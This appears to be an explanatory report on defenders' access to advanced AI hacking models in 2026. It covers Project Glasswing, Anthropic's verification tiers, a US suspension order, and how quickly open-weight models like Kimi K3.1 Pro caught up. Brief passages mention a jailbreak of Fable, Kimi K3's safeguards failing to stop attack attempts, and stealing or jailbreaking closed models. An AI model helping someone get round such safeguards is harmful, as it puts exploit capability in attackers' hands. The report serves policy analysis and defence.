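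The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* quotes critics who replied that sharing findings still left most organisations without the model. They were right that a warning is a poor substitute for access. A small bank could learn about a flaw in software that JPMorganChase also uses, but it could not use the model to search for flaws in programs that only the small bank uses.

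### What was fixed, and who was left out

Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the day of the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. This figure does not show how many were fixed, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported separately to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

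The first group was strong in technology, but Anthropic admitted that power, water, health care and communications had not been well represented. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. This brought the total to about 200. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the programme directly reached at most one in a thousand of them, although patches to widely used software protect many more.

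Access also depended on the US government. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the next version, and Fable 5, a public model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both off for everyone. Anthropic says the order followed a report of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, a request defenders would also make. Even the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and that the government lifted the remaining controls after about three weeks. The older Mythos Preview stayed available, so Glasswing partners could keep working.

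### How access is divided now

Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The original Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
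| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic relies partly on cybersecurity's existing institutions to decide whom to trust. A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier by showing that it is a CVE numbering authority or a full member of FIRST, and a company with its own testers can offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as part of its evidence. Smaller firms can qualify another way but must submit more paperwork. An independent researcher can join only the Defense tier, which covers confirming a flaw but not developing attack tools.

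The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. That is understandable for tools that could be used to attack a power grid, but it gives one country a say in which foreign companies can test their own grids with the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. For now the company makes the decisions and can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

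Everyone else can use Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards block or limit help in dangerous areas. Biologists who need fewer restrictions apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### How long does the head start last?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had almost no lead over its closest rival. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, could filter requests and ban accounts. Defenders have until an open-weight model reaches the same level to prepare, because anyone can then run it without supervision.

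In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, came out in June. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on a long simulated attack. One long attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models.

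Later that month, another Chinese model seemed to show a longer lag. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It produced no exploit that gave full control of the target, while the best American models averaged 20. It did better on a simulated company network, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

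The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If a model is trained on the answers of another model that refuses to help with hacking, it will presumably learn less about hacking than about other subjects. Filters on public models would then lengthen the head start.

If so, the effect did not last. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November, so open-weight models took about five months to catch up with Mythos 5. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was earlier and weaker than Mythos 5, so on this measure its head start had also ended by then.

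| Defenders | Earliest access | Days before 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners | 7 April, or some weeks earlier | At least 211 |
| The second group of about 150 | 2 June | At most 155 |
| New Red Team applicants | About 20 October, if approved on time | 15 |

Vendors in Schoen's data took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw even before AI tools could help, so seven months is long enough to fix one found at the start, but not to check and repair 10,000 flaws and get every user to install the patches. The organisations that waited for the October programme had almost no head start on this level of ability, but they have access to newer models, including Mythos 5.2, which can find flaws that Kimi K3.1 Pro may miss. Defenders with access can keep a lead of several months as long as closed models continue to improve. Those without it face attackers who have last spring's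 best tools.

These dates are only a rough guide. Simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones, and neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest test. Someone who stole or jailbroke a closed model could also use its abilities sooner. AISI warns against applying its July figures to abilities other than hacking. Even the same number of months would help less in biology, because researchers would have to spend them developing treatments and might not finish in time.

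### Taking attack material out of training

Moonshot tried to limit the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training exercises. It removed both but kept ordinary programming.

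Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full material. Each had three attempts at writing a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The full version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one on 81.0 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

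The comparison is valuable because few developers publish one. It suggests that most of the hacking ability came with general programming skill, so removing much more of it would probably make the model worse at programming. The test used flaws that were already public, so the remaining ability is also the kind that makes the patch gap dangerous. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material.

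Moonshot argues that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help people such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It does not want its open releases to advance the most dangerous abilities available anywhere, and it said Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result broadly supports this claim, because the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched was four months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. If other open-weight developers adopted the same rule, defenders could count on at least three months' warning. But an independent tester would need to check each model before its release, and AISI published its comparison five weeks after the weights became public.
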